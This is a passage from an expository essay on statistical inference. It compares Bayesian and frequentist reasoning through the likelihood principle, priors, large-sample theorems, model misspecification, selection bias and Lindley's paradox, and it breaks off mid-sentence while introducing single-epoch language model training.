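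The distance d is an ancillary statistic, and a frequentist who conditions on it gets the same figures as the Bayesian without using a prior. Welch's example is therefore a strong argument for conditioning but a weak one for priors. The model is also unusual because the data can rule out some values of θ with certainty. Spanos (2012), in *Revisiting the Berger location model*, asks whether a related Bayesian example is "rigged". A milder form of the problem occurs with the ordinary t interval for a mean, which researchers use every day. Wider t intervals contain the true value more often than narrower ones. Zabell (1992) recounts how a 1963 result by Robert Buehler and Alan Feddersen on subsets of intervals like these refuted an intuition on which Fisher had based part of his theory.

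Conditioning on ancillary statistics also has limits. In an experiment with exactly ten planned trials, the number of successes contains all the information the data provide about the success rate, and no part of it is ancillary. In other problems, no single ancillary statistic works for every value of the unknown.

### The likelihood principle

The American statistician Allan Birnbaum argued in 1962 that anyone who accepts Cox's reasoning must also accept a much stronger claim, the *likelihood principle*. His statement of it, reprinted in *The likelihood principle does not entail a 'sure thing'* (2015), holds that the evidential meaning of an outcome is "fully characterized by giving the likelihood function". Under this principle, two results with proportional likelihoods are equivalent evidence about θ, whatever experiments produced them.

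Suppose one laboratory planned ten trials and had nine successes. A second planned to continue until the first failure, which came on the tenth trial. If each trial succeeds with probability θ, the probability of the result is 10θ⁹(1 − θ) for the first laboratory and θ⁹(1 − θ) for the second. The factor of 10 cancels in Bayes' theorem, so with a uniform prior both reach the same Beta(10, 2) posterior. A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed, if the hypothesis under test is true. It therefore depends on outcomes that did not happen, and the two plans allow different ones. In a test of θ = 1/2 against a higher rate, the p-value is 0.011 for the first laboratory and 0.002 for the second.

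Birnbaum started from two premises. One is Cox's conditionality. The other is sufficiency, which concerns summaries that keep everything in the data that bears on θ. If two outcomes of one experiment have the same value of such a summary, they are equivalent evidence. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Imagine that a coin toss had decided which laboratory's plan to follow.
2. By conditionality, each laboratory's result is equivalent to the same result in this coin-toss experiment.
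3. Within the coin-toss experiment, the two results have proportional likelihoods. A summary that records only that one of the two occurred, and not which, therefore loses nothing about θ.
4. By sufficiency, the two results are equivalent within the coin-toss experiment.
5. The two laboratories' results are therefore equivalent without the coin toss.

In *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, Mayo (2014) objects that steps 2 and 4 require incompatible calculations. A frequentist who follows step 4 averages over the two plans and assigns both laboratories a p-value of about 0.006. Under Cox's principle, as Mayo reads it, the frequentist must not average, and must instead use 0.011 for one laboratory and 0.002 for the other. The frequentist cannot do both, so the equivalence does not extend to the original results. Mayo also notes that Birnbaum later blamed what he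 called "the monster of the likelihood axiom" on his own formulation of conditionality as an equivalence.

Defenders of the proof answer that Mayo changed its premises. *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014) argues that Birnbaum's conditionality was an equivalence between results, not an instruction about which calculation to use. Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, add that her version of sufficiency also differs from his.

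*Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams* (Lincovil Curivil and Patriota, 2026) has since settled the logic for finite models, with proofs checked in the programming language Lean. If conditionality means that the two results it relates are equal as evidence, it implies the likelihood principle even without sufficiency, because a chain of four conditioning steps connects any two results with proportional likelihoods. Whether conditionality should mean this is still open. A frequentist can consistently treat it as a one-way rule about which experiment to use in the calculation, and then the likelihood principle does not follow. I think Mayo's objection is stronger against the premise that the results are equal as evidence than against the proof.

 

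Whether to condition only on the data in hand matters a lot when researchers decide as they go how much data to collect. In Mayo's example, a researcher takes readings with a known standard deviation until their mean is just significantly different from zero at the 5% level, which happens after 169 readings. The researcher is certain to reach significance eventually, even if the true mean θ is zero. With a flat prior, the 95% credible interval would then exclude zero every time, so its coverage would be 0% if θ were zero.

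A Bayesian can answer that a flat prior gives no probability to θ being exactly zero, so anyone who takes that possibility seriously needs another prior. Suppose the prior puts half its probability on zero and spreads the rest in a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ. The 169 readings then raise the probability of zero from 50% to 66%, so the problem in this case came from the choice of prior, not from conditioning on the data.

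For Mayo, the way a researcher collected the data is part of the evidence. On the principle she and Cox proposed, a result is strong evidence against a hypothesis only if a less discordant result would have been very probable had the hypothesis been correct. Her idea of *severity* applies this to any claim. A claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and if, were it false, data that agree less well would very probably have arisen. For the two laboratories, the figures are:

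| Claim about the success rate | Severity, ten trials planned | Severity, stop at first failure | Posterior probability, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Above 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

Severity is higher under the second plan because the single failure had to come last, and nine straight successes are less likely than nine in any order. A Bayesian who knows the results of all ten trials sees no reason for the plan to matter. Mayo thinks the plan matters because it determines how easily a false claim could have passed.

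### Coherence and the choice of prior

Even if one accepts Birnbaum's conclusion, it supports only the use of the likelihood. The coherence argument, which de Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage developed, also supports the use of a prior and a posterior.

De Finetti defined a person's probability for a claim as the price at which they would buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true. Suppose a doctor would pay 60p for a ticket on a procedure working more than 80% of the time, and 50p for a ticket on it working 80% of the time or less. If the doctor buys both, exactly one will pay, so the doctor spends £1.10 to receive £1 and loses 10p whatever the truth is. De Finetti proved that a person is safe from such sure losses only if their prices obey the rules of probability.

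The same reasoning applies to data. Suppose a ticket on the procedure is refunded unless the next ten trials produce nine successes. To avoid a sure loss, the doctor must price it at the probability that the ticket wins and the nine successes occur, divided by the probability of nine successes. This ratio is the conditional probability in Bayes' theorem. Savage reached a similar result in 1954 from rules for choosing consistently between actions. A person who follows those rules acts as if maximizing expected benefit under some probability distribution.

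The doctor sets the price of the refundable ticket before the trials, but nothing in these arguments forces the doctor to adopt it as a new probability afterwards. That step needs the updating principle, which Yan and colleagues distinguish from the formula. The argument also assumes one price for both buying and selling. Someone who knows little about the procedure might prefer to buy only below 30p and sell only above 70p, which would not lead to a sure loss.

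Above all, coherence does not determine the prior. The uniform prior and the sceptic's Beta(10, 10) are both coherent, but they give very different estimates after nine successes in ten trials. Some statisticians try to avoid the choice by calculating a default prior from the model. Jeffreys' rule does this, but the prior it produces depends on the plan for collecting the data. The posterior mean is 0.86 for the laboratory that planned ten trials and 0.90 for the one that stopped at the first failure. A Bayesian who uses the rule therefore violates the likelihood principle too.

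Liu (2026), in *Inferential Models*, gives an example in which the order of the data matters. The unknown is the correlation ρ between two measurements with known means and variances. An analyst can replace each pair of measurements with its sum and difference without losing information. Applying Jeffreys' rule to the sums first gives a prior proportional to 1/(1 + ρ), while starting with the differences gives 1/(1 − ρ). Using both together gives a third prior. The same data therefore lead to different posteriors. Liu concludes that Bayesians should use priors that express real information and should not describe formal priors as objective.

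### Guarantees without a prior

Frequentist methods such as *conformal prediction* offer guarantees that hold for finite data without a prior. Suppose a model forecasts recovery times, and a doctor tests it on 19 patients whose data were not used to fit it. The largest error is eight days. The doctor then predicts that the next patient's recovery time will be within eight days of the forecast. If the 20 patients are exchangeable, the probability that the new patient's error will exceed the other 19 is at most 1 in 20. The prediction therefore has at least 95% coverage, however poor the model is. With ten test patients, the method could guarantee at most 10/11, or about 91%, coverage unless the interval were infinitely wide.

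This guarantee is an average over patients and over the test groups the doctor might have had. Coverage could be 100% for the 80% of patients who are easy to predict and only 75% for the rest, and still average 95%. This is Cox's problem again, because the doctor may know that the next patient is hard to predict. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, also stresses that the method cannot establish whether new cases are exchangeable with the old ones. The guarantee also covers only future outcomes, whereas a posterior describes parameters too, as red-portal points out in *Will Conformal Predictions Replace Bayesian Inference*.

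Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, go further and argue that posterior probabilities can themselves mislead. Satellite operators estimate how far apart two objects will pass, and many then calculate the probability of a collision, meaning that the distance is less than the objects' combined radius. When tracking is poor, the probability distribution for the objects' relative position spreads over such a large area that very little of it falls within that radius. If the standard deviation in each direction is ten times the combined radius, the probability of a collision cannot exceed about 0.5%, even when the best estimate is a direct hit, so the operator will be at least 99.5% confident of safety whether or not the satellites are about to collide.

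Even a low alarm threshold fails when uncertainty is large enough. A NASA group treats any collision probability above 0.00044 as high risk. When the uncertainty is ten times the two objects' combined radius, that rule detects about 91% of impending head-on collisions. At 20 times it detects 65%, and beyond about 34 times it detects none.

Balch and colleagues' *false confidence theorem* generalizes the example. For almost any continuous posterior in common use, some false claim will nearly always receive a high probability. Balch and colleagues prove this by taking a range around the true value so narrow that the posterior hardly ever gives it much probability. The claim that the true value lies outside this range is false, but its probability is nearly always close to one.

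In this general form, the theorem is less alarming than it sounds. After nine successes in ten, the uniform prior gives a 99.9% probability that the success rate is outside the range 0.8999 to 0.9001. That claim is false if the rate is exactly 0.9, but it is hard to think of a decision that would suffer. Balch and colleagues accept that one must ask in each case whether an affected claim matters in practice, and a claim about a collision clearly does.

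Balch and colleagues conclude that frequentists are right and Bayesians wrong about such probabilities. But a Bayesian can reply that, if true distances are as widely spread as the flat prior implies, almost all encounters with such poor tracking end safely. A 0.5% risk might also be ample reason to move an expensive satellite. The disagreement is partly about which error rate matters. Few of the encounters with poor tracking are collisions, but an operator who takes the probability at face value will miss the ones that are. Balch and colleagues want operators to move a satellite whenever the regions of uncertainty overlap. This limits the share of collisions they miss, but probably leads to many unnecessary manoeuvres.

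*Inferential models*, the subject of Liu's review, are meant to give statements about the data in hand that also have guaranteed error rates. The analyst first writes the data in terms of θ and a random quantity with a known distribution, such as reading = θ + noise. After the reading is taken, the noise has a fixed but unseen value. The analyst predicts that value with a random set, designed to miss it at a controlled rate, and works out which values of θ are compatible with the set. The *belief* in a claim is the probability that all of these values satisfy it, and its *plausibility* is the probability that at least one does. A true claim has a plausibility of 5% or less in at most 5% of repeated datasets.

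The results often match standard ones. In one of Liu's examples, 25 readings with a standard deviation of 1 have a mean of 0.42. The plausibility that θ is zero is 3.6%, which is the ordinary p-value, and the values with a plausibility above 5% form the usual 95% confidence interval. The difference is clearer for success rates. For nine successes in ten, a forerunner of the method that Liu describes gives a belief of 0.62 that the rate is above 80% and 0.11 that it is below, with the remaining 0.27 committed to neither claim. Bayesian inference with a uniform prior must divide all the belief between the two claims, giving 0.68 and 0.32. Similarly, an operator with poor tracking data could have little belief in a collision and little belief in safety.

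A guarantee that holds for every possible θ can require a wider interval. For example, when two groups have unknown and unequal variances, the guaranteed interval for the difference between their means is often wider than the usual approximate one. Liu accepts that Bayes' theorem is the natural method when a genuine prior is available. The case for inferential models is therefore strongest when data are few and prior information is too weak to justify a distribution.

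### Calibrated Bayes and model checking

Many statisticians combine the two approaches. In *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician*, Donald Rubin reads both Fisher and Neyman as having wanted, at least when young, a distribution for the unknown quantity given the observed data, though they differed over the mathematics for finding it. Rubin had argued in 1984 that applied Bayesians should use frequency calculations to validate and monitor their analyses, a position Roderick Little later promoted as *calibrated Bayes*. Under this approach, an analyst draws conclusions from the posterior but chooses and tests the model partly by how its intervals would perform in repeated use. An example is calculating that the uniform-prior interval has 93% coverage when the true rate is 0.9.

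Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi, in *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013), treat the model assumed in computing a posterior, including its prior, as a hypothesis to test and improve. They object to the common view that Bayesians learn by giving probabilities to rival models and updating them. They argue that usually none of the models is true, and that updating cannot reveal a fault that all of them share. In a posterior predictive check, the analyst draws parameter values from the posterior, simulates new datasets from them, and looks for ways the real data differ from the simulated data.

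The 1,000 trials came in ten batches, each of which succeeded or failed as a whole. If the trials were independent, as the model assumes, the sequence should switch between success and failure about 180 times. With one failed batch, it switches only once or twice. No simulated dataset would switch so rarely, so the check would reveal the fault, which can't be seen in the posterior for the success rate.

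Such a check compares the data with datasets that did not occur. Mayo argues that this does not break the likelihood principle, because the principle presupposes an adequate model and does not apply while the model is in doubt. An analyst can therefore condition on the data to estimate θ and still use hypothetical data to test the model.

Checking a model also requires data. One failure in ten trials gives no pattern of failures to examine, so many wrong models would pass. A larger sample makes a model's faults easier to find, but it also narrows the posterior of a wrong model that nobody has checked.

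## What large samples settle and what they leave uncertain

Analysts who start from different priors usually come to agree as they see more of the same data. Suppose a procedure succeeds in 60% of trials. One analyst starts from the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1). A colleague who has seen the procedure do well elsewhere starts from Beta(20, 5), which has a mean of 0.8 and the weight of 25 earlier observations. Their posterior means, with 95% credible intervals, are:

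| Trials | Successes | Starting from Beta(1, 1) | Starting from Beta(20, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0.58 (0.31 to 0.83) | 0.74 (0.59 to 0.87) |
| 100 | 60 | 0.60 (0.50 to 0.69) | 0.64 (0.55 to 0.72) |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 0.60 (0.59 to 0.61) | 0.60 (0.59 to 0.61) |

After ten trials the two could reasonably make opposite decisions. If the procedure is worth adopting only when it works more than 70% of the time, the uniform prior gives a 21% probability that it is good enough, and the optimistic prior gives 73%. After 100 trials the probabilities are about 2% and 8%, and after 10,000 both are practically zero.

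The optimistic prior, which is worth 25 observations, raises the estimate above the observed 0.6 by 5/(25 + n) after n trials. The posterior standard deviation shrinks more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so the prior's effect shrinks relative to the remaining uncertainty. The increase is about twice the standard deviation after ten trials, nearly equal to it after 100, and a tenth of it after 10,000.

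### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

The general result behind this example is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Pierre-Simon Laplace had an early version by 1820, and the statistician Lucien Le Cam gave the theorem its name in 1953 and proved it in greater generality. According to the theorem, the posterior approaches a normal distribution that does not depend on the prior. Bickel and Kleijn (2012), in *The Semiparametric Bernstein–von Mises Theorem*, state it for cases that meet these conditions:

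- The observations are independent draws from one distribution, and the model includes that distribution.
- The model has a fixed, finite number of parameters, and their true value is not at the edge of the permitted range.
- Different parameter values imply different distributions, and with enough data a test can tell the true value from all values more than a given distance away.
- Near the true value, the logarithm of the likelihood is close to a parabola, and it has a definite peak.
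- The prior density is continuous and greater than zero at the true value.

For a single parameter the conclusion is then

posterior of θ ≈ normal distribution with mean θ̂ and variance 1/(nI).

Here θ̂ can be the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of θ that makes the data most probable. I is the *Fisher information*, which measures how sharply the log-likelihood per observation curves at the true value. The approximation improves in the strong sense that the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any set of values tends to zero.

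In outline, the proof starts with the log-likelihood. This is a sum of n terms, so its peak becomes sharper as n grows. Only values of θ within a few multiples of 1/√n of the peak keep appreciable probability. Over that range the log-likelihood is nearly a parabola, and the exponential of a downward parabola is a normal curve. A continuous prior is nearly constant over the same range, so it cancels when we scale the posterior to have total probability 1.

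For a success rate θ, the Fisher information per trial is I = 1/(θ(1 − θ)). After 900 successes in 1,000 trials, the normal approximation gives a 95% interval of 0.88 to 0.92, which matches the exact posterior interval under a uniform prior to two decimal places. After nine successes in ten trials, the approximation gives 0.71 to 1.09, which includes impossible rates above 1, while the exact interval is 0.59 to 0.98.

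The theorem also settles part of the argument between Bayesians and frequentists. Over repeated samples, θ̂ varies around the true value with the same variance as the posterior, 1/(nI). If the theorem's conditions hold, a 95% credible interval therefore has close to 95% coverage when n is large, whatever the prior. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, call this the basis for treating credible sets as valid confidence sets.

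The theorem's conclusion can fail when its conditions are not met. If the prior is flat between 0.8 and 1 and zero elsewhere, the posterior can never reach a true rate of 0.6. It will concentrate just above 0.8 and grow narrower as data accumulate. Welch's example with two draws from a uniform distribution also falls outside the theorem, because the likelihood drops abruptly to zero instead of curving away from a peak. Mathematicians have relaxed some of the other requirements. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, proves versions without the usual smoothness assumptions for cases in which the logarithms of the likelihood and the prior are both concave, meaning that their graphs never bend upwards.

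Even when every condition holds, the theorem describes what happens in nearly all large samples, and a particular sample may be an exception. In a lecture published in 1962, Savage imagined 200 readings from a double exponential distribution, which has a sharp point at its centre. If 100 readings fall below −1 and 100 above +1, the likelihood is the same for every possible centre between −1 and +1. Such a sample is extremely improbable, but it would give no information about where in that range the centre lies. The posterior would show this, but the usual large-sample standard error would not.

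### Stable estimation

Savage's lecture also contains an argument about when an analyst may replace an actual but vague prior with a flat one. The argument does not require the sample size to go to infinity. Savage called it "precise measurement", and he, Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman developed it as *stable estimation* in a 1963 paper for psychologists.

His example is a potato held in the hand. The holder could not draw a prior curve for its weight, but can say that between 100 and 300 grams the curve varies by at most a few per cent over any 10-gram stretch, because nobody can feel the difference between 146 and 147 grams. The holder can also say that no point on the curve is enormously higher, say 1,000 times higher, than the lowest point in that range. The holder then weighs the potato on a balance whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 gram, and reads 174.3 grams.

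The likelihood is almost zero for weights more than 5 grams from the reading. Within 5 grams, the prior is nearly constant, so it changes the relative probabilities of different weights by only a few per cent. With a flat prior, the probability that the weight lies outside this range would be about 0.00006%. Even a prior 1,000 times higher there could raise that probability only to about 0.06%. The holder's opinion is therefore close to a normal distribution centred on 174.3 grams with a standard deviation of 1 gram, even though there was only one reading.

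The potato example shows that agreement depends on how precise the data are relative to the prior, not on the number of observations as such. The argument fails if the prior has a sharp peak, as it would if the holder had weighed what was probably the same potato yesterday. A peak near 174.3 grams would make the posterior narrower than the balance alone justifies, and a peak 4 or 5 grams away would conflict with the new reading and could not be ignored.

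An analyst can check these conditions for the data in hand, an advantage over a limit theorem. After 60 successes in 100, the Beta(20, 5) prior density varies more than 60-fold across the interval that the uniform prior gives, so a flat prior is a poor substitute for it. After 6,000 successes in 10,000, the density varies by a factor of about 1.5 across the corresponding interval, and using a flat prior instead shifts the estimate by an amount that is negligible for most purposes.

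### Many observations but few for each unknown

The theorem assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow, but in many large datasets both grow together. Angelino, Johnson and Adams (2016), in *Patterns of Scalable Bayesian Inference*, accept that Bayesian methods may have little to add for "tall" data, which have many observations and few parameters. But an internet company with terabytes of records may have only a few for each of its newest customers, and it especially wants to make good recommendations to them. A healthcare company wants a careful prediction for each patient, even when many of that patient's measurements are missing. Astronomers have catalogues of hundreds of billions of stars, galaxies and quasars, and must estimate the properties of each one from very weak observations.

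A *hierarchical model* handles such data by assuming that the parameters of related groups come from a common distribution. Suppose that group j has a true mean θⱼ, that these true means are normally distributed with mean μ and variance τ², and that readings within a group scatter around its true mean with variance σ². The average ȳⱼ of n readings from group j has variance σ²/n. The common distribution serves as the prior for θⱼ, and the group's average supplies the likelihood.

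Both are normal curves, and multiplying normal curves adds their precisions, where precision means one divided by the variance. The posterior precision is therefore n/σ² + 1/τ², and the posterior mean is an average weighted by precision:

posterior mean of θⱼ = w ȳⱼ + (1 − w) μ, where w = n / (n + σ²/τ²).

The ratio σ²/τ² is the *prior effective sample size*, the number of observations that would carry as much information as the prior, as a + b was for the beta prior. When groups differ little, τ² is small and the ratio is large, so the model pulls each group's estimate strongly towards the overall mean. This effect is called *shrinkage*.

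For example, a company might have a million ratings, ten from each of 100,000 customers. Suppose each customer's ratings have a variance of 1 around that customer's long-run average, and these averages have a variance of 0.1 between customers. The prior effective sample size is then ten, so w is 0.5. A customer whose ten ratings average 0.6 above the overall mean has an estimated long-run average 0.3 above it, with a 95% interval from about 0.14 below to 0.74 above. Although the company knows the overall mean to within about 0.003, it does not know whether this customer is more generous than most.

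If the company had ten times as many customers but still only ten ratings from each, it would have ten million ratings, and the interval for each customer would be as wide as before. To give a customer's own average a weight of 0.9, the company would need 90 ratings from that customer.

Combining the two sources of information still halves the expected squared error. The weighted average gives 0.05, compared with 0.1 for either each customer's own average or the overall mean used for everybody. This matters most for extreme cases. The highest of the 100,000 raw averages will typically be nearly 2 above the overall mean, but that customer's true mean will on average be only half as far above it, because the rest of the apparent lead is luck.

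In this example nobody has to invent the prior, because 100,000 groups determine μ, τ² and σ² almost exactly. A frequentist can use the same formula with these estimates. The assumption that all customers come from one bell-shaped distribution does need defending. If a few hundred accounts were automated and always gave the top rating, the formula would wrongly pull their estimated averages towards the middle. The company has enough groups to notice this, but a clinical trial that shares information between five groups of patients has too few to notice a similar problem.

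Machine-learning models also have many parameters. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2014) argue in *Big Learning with Bayesian Methods* that the capacity of these models has grown faster than the information available to fit them. This suggests that much remains uncertain about individual parameters, but it does not show that averaging over the uncertainty would improve a network's predictions.

### When the model is wrong

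Kleijn and van der Vaart prove a version of the theorem for models that leave out the true distribution. The posterior still becomes normal, but it narrows around the parameter value whose distribution is closest to the true one. The measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of an observation and its probability under the model. The maximum likelihood estimate approaches the same value, so frequentist inference with the same model has the same problem.

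When a model is wrong, the version of it closest to the truth can still give a bad answer to the question. Suppose that patients' recovery times are spread evenly between 0 and 20 days, so the median is ten days. An analyst assumes an exponential distribution, under which short times are the most common and a few are very long. The closest exponential distribution has the right mean, ten days, but its median is 6.9 days. If ten patients take ten days on average to recover, a standard default prior leads to a 95% interval for the median of about 4 to 14 days, which contains the true value. With 10,000 patients and the same average, the interval narrows to 6.8 to 7.1 days and excludes the true value.

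The large sample is dangerous only if the analyst skips the kind of check Gelman and Shalizi recommend, which would reveal this fault. Under the fitted model, about 14% of patients would take longer than 20 days, but none of the 10,000 patients do. With only ten patients, the model would produce no such case 23% of the time, so finding none would not raise much suspicion.

Even when the closest value is the one the analyst wants, the posterior can have the wrong width. With n observations, the posterior variance is about 1/(nD), where D is the average curvature of the log-likelihood per observation at the closest value. The variance of the estimate over repeated samples is about V/(nD²), where V is the variance of the per-observation slope at the same value. The two agree if V = D, which holds when the model is right. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*,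 calls the correct expression, V/(nD²), the sandwich covariance because, with several parameters, the matrix V stands between two copies of the inverse of D.

Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate this with a model that assumes readings have a variance of 1 when their true variance is σ². The posterior centres on the right mean, but its 95% interval extends 1.96/√n either side when it should extend 1.96σ/√n. If the true standard deviation is 2, coverage is 67%, and if it is 10, coverage is 16%. If it is 0.5, the interval is twice as wide as it should be and coverage is above 99.9%. More data does not change these figures, because both widths shrink at the same rate.

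When a procedure's trials succeed or fail together in batches of 100, an analyst who treats the trials as independent will report intervals that are ten times too narrow and contain the true value about 16% of the time, even after thousands of batches.

Bochkina reviews several ways to build a distribution for θ that behaves like the ordinary posterior when the model is right and has roughly the sandwich variance when it is wrong. These methods correct the interval's width, but they cannot help the analyst who wanted the median recovery time, because that interval is in the wrong place. Bochkina also describes simulations in which the posterior came to resemble a mixture of several distributions in the model instead of settling on the closest single one. The mixture was closer to the truth than any one of those distributions.

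### When the sample is selected

A dataset can also be large and unrepresentative. The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out in 2018 how much this matters. For any sample from a finite population, the difference between the sample average and the population average is exactly

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity across the population, and ρ is the correlation, across the population, between being in the sample and the value of the quantity. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero, and closer in larger populations. Nothing keeps it close to zero when people decide for themselves whether to answer.

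Meng compared answers to a large survey about the 2016 United States presidential election with the actual votes, and estimated ρ at about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump, a tiny correlation. If Trump's supporters were half of eligible voters and 1% of all eligible voters responded, this correlation would mean that about 0.95% of his supporters responded, compared with 1.05% of everyone else.

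One per cent of eligible voters is about 2.3 million people. With σ at 0.5, the formula gives an error of 2.5 percentage points. The usual 95% interval for a sample that size extends less than 0.1 points either way, and so does the credible interval from a uniform prior and the binomial model. To find how much the survey is really worth, one can set its squared error equal to that of a simple random sample, σ²/m, and solve for m:

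m = f / ((1 − f) ρ²) ≈ 400.

The 2.3 million responses give an estimate about as accurate as one from 400 people chosen at random. Meng called this the "big data paradox": the more data there are, the more surely we fool ourselves. The error falls as the sample covers more of the population, but the reported interval shrinks too. If half of all eligible voters answered and ρ stayed the same, the estimate would still be only as accurate as one from 40,000 random responses.

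A Bayesian can put ρ into the model as another unknown. The responses alone provide almost no information about it, because they don't cover people who did not respond. If the analyst's prior for ρ is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.005, the 95% interval for Trump's support in the 1% survey extends about 5 points either way. Nearly all of that width comes from the prior. As with Young's hidden coin, reducing this uncertainty requires a different kind of data, such as past election results that show how earlier surveys went wrong, or a small survey in which researchers follow up with every person selected.

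### Testing whether an effect is exactly zero

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem requires a continuous prior. An analyst testing whether an effect is exactly zero usually assigns a positive probability to zero itself, and then the choice of prior can matter at any sample size. The best-known consequence is Lindley's paradox, which the British statistician Dennis Lindley published in 1957.

Take n readings with known standard deviation σ and unknown mean θ. The null hypothesis is that θ is zero. Under the alternative, θ has a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation τ. The average of the readings is then normal with variance σ²/n under the null hypothesis, and with variance τ² + σ²/n under the alternative. Let z be the observed average divided by its standard error, σ/√n. Dividing one normal density by the other gives the *Bayes factor*, the amount by which the data multiply the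 odds for the null hypothesis:

B = √(1 + nτ²/σ²) × exp(−(z²/2) × nτ²/(σ² + nτ²)).

Suppose z is 1.96, so that the result is just significant at the 5% level, τ equals σ, and the prior odds are even. With ten readings, the odds for the null hypothesis are about 0.6, which is mild evidence against it. With 100 readings they are 1.5, and with 10,000 they are about 15. The same p-value of 0.05 can therefore accompany mild evidence for an effect in a small study and fairly strong evidence against one in a large study. Mayo's example, with 169 readings, falls in between.

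A z-value of 1.96 means different things at different sample sizes. With 10,000 readings, it corresponds to an observed average of only 0.02σ. Under the null hypothesis, we would expect averages about that small. The data still fit the null hypothesis poorly, but they fit the alternative even worse. Under the alternative, the prior spreads θ over about 2σ either side of zero, so an average within 0.02σ of zero would be surprising.

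With a large sample, the prior's width barely changes the estimate of an effect's size, but it still matters when testing whether there is an effect. For large n, the Bayes factor for the null hypothesis is nearly proportional to τ, the prior's standard deviation. Increasing τ from σ to 10σ raises the odds for the null after 10,000 readings from 15 to about 146, while the 95% credible interval for the effect stays at about 0 to 0.04σ. If τ is only 0.02σ, the odds are about 0.5, and the data favour an effect.

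Many Bayesians conclude that p-values are misleading. Etz (2016), in *Sunday Bayes*, quotes a paper which argues that for precise hypotheses, p-values essentially always overstate the evidence against the null. A simple calculation supports this. Even if the alternative were a single value of θ, chosen after seeing the data to match the observed average exactly, z = 1.96 would shift the odds against the null by a factor of only about 7. Many readers would take "significant at 5%" to mean stronger evidence than that.

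But the paradox also counts against the Bayesian test. The result depends on τ, which the analyst may have chosen casually, and on the idea that the effect might be exactly zero. Analysts often use a point hypothesis to mean that an effect is too small to matter, which is harmless while the effects they would dismiss are smaller than the standard error. With a million readings the standard error is 0.001σ, and few hypotheses about drugs or teaching methods are meant to be that exact. It is usually more useful to compare an interval for the effect with the smallest effect worth having. The test makes more sense when a theory implies a value of exactly zero.

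### Models with no fixed number of parameters

Some models leave the whole shape of a distribution open, so they have in effect infinitely many parameters. In these models, one can't rely on data to overwhelm the prior. According to Bickel and Kleijn, David Freedman showed in 1963 that a natural and seemingly harmless prior can lead the posterior away from the truth no matter how much data arrive. Freedman and Persi Diaconis later gave an example of estimating the centre of a symmetric distribution of unknown shape, where the estimate swings back and forth between two wrong values as data accumulate.

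Other results are more encouraging. In 1965, Lorraine Schwartz found general conditions under which the posterior converges to the truth. Bickel and Kleijn extend the Bernstein–von Mises theorem to models in which the quantity of interest is an ordinary parameter and only the rest of the model is unrestricted. An example is estimating the slope of one variable in a regression where another variable's effect may follow any smooth curve. Their conditions are demanding, and they conclude that a carelessly chosen prior for such a model can have unintended consequences.

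### Twelve observations

A limit theorem does not specify how large a sample must be. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem would still be true if the posterior were badly wrong for the first million observations, so it gives no assurance about a posterior based on twelve. Bochkina describes bounds that apply to finite samples. For one common class of models, the bound on the error from replacing the log-likelihood with a parabola is proportional to nr³, where r is the distance from the closest parameter value. Over a range of two standard deviations, r is proportional to 1/√n, so the bound falls only as 1/√n. It is about 29 times as large with twelve observations as with 10,000.

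Suppose twelve patients receive a treatment and all recover. The large-sample formula gives a recovery rate of 1 with a standard error of zero, which is absurd. The exact posterior is more sensible but depends on the prior. There is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 21% under a uniform prior, 15% under the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), and 24% under a Beta(20, 5) prior on the recovery rate. After 1,200 recoveries in 1,200 patients, these limits would fall to about 0.25%, 0.16% and 0.75%. The ratios between them would be larger than before because the observed failure rate is zero, the lowest possible value. Whether these differences matter depends on how serious a failure is.

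The doctor with twelve patients can check Savage's conditions. The likelihood after twelve recoveries stays above a tenth of its maximum for any recovery rate over about 0.83, so a flat prior is a safe substitute only for priors that are nearly level from there to 1. The Jeffreys prior rises without limit as the rate approaches 1, and Beta(20, 5) falls to zero, so neither qualifies. Savage mentioned the problem of setting an upper limit on a danger from a perfect safety record. He thought such data may not justify a complete posterior but can still support useful inequalities. For the twelve patients, one such inequality is that the failure rate is below a quarter, which has at least 95% probability under all three priors.

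## The argument that abundant data make Bayesian averaging unnecessary for prediction

A company training a large language model may have trillions of *tokens* (words or parts of words) of text and only enough computing power to go through them once. Aitchison argued in November 2024 that training for a single pass, or *epoch*, already serves the same goal as Bayesian averaging.

### From the training loss to the Bayesian average

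A neural network takes an input x, such as the beginning of a sentence, and gives a probability Q(y | x) to each possible output y, such as the next token. These probabilities depend on the network's *weights*, w, the numbers that training adjusts. The usual score for one example is the log loss, −log Q(y | x). It is zero if the network was certain of what happened, and it grows without limit as the probability of what happened approaches zero. The training loss is the average over the N examples in the dataset:

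training loss = −(1/N) Σ log Q(yᵢ | xᵢ).

If no input occurs twice and the network is flexible enough, this loss is lowest when the network gives probability 1 to the output observed with each input. If only one patient in the training data had a particular set of test results, and that patient recovered, the network would then be certain that the next patient with those results will recover. Aitchison identifies overfitting with this complete certainty at the training inputs.

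A forecaster wants a low loss on new data. If θ* stands for the unknown parameters of the process that produces the data, the quantity to minimize is

true loss = −E[log Q(y | x)],

where E is the expected value over new inputs and outputs from that process. Nobody can calculate it, because nobody knows θ*. A Bayesian can average it over the posterior for θ*. For any one input, the result is

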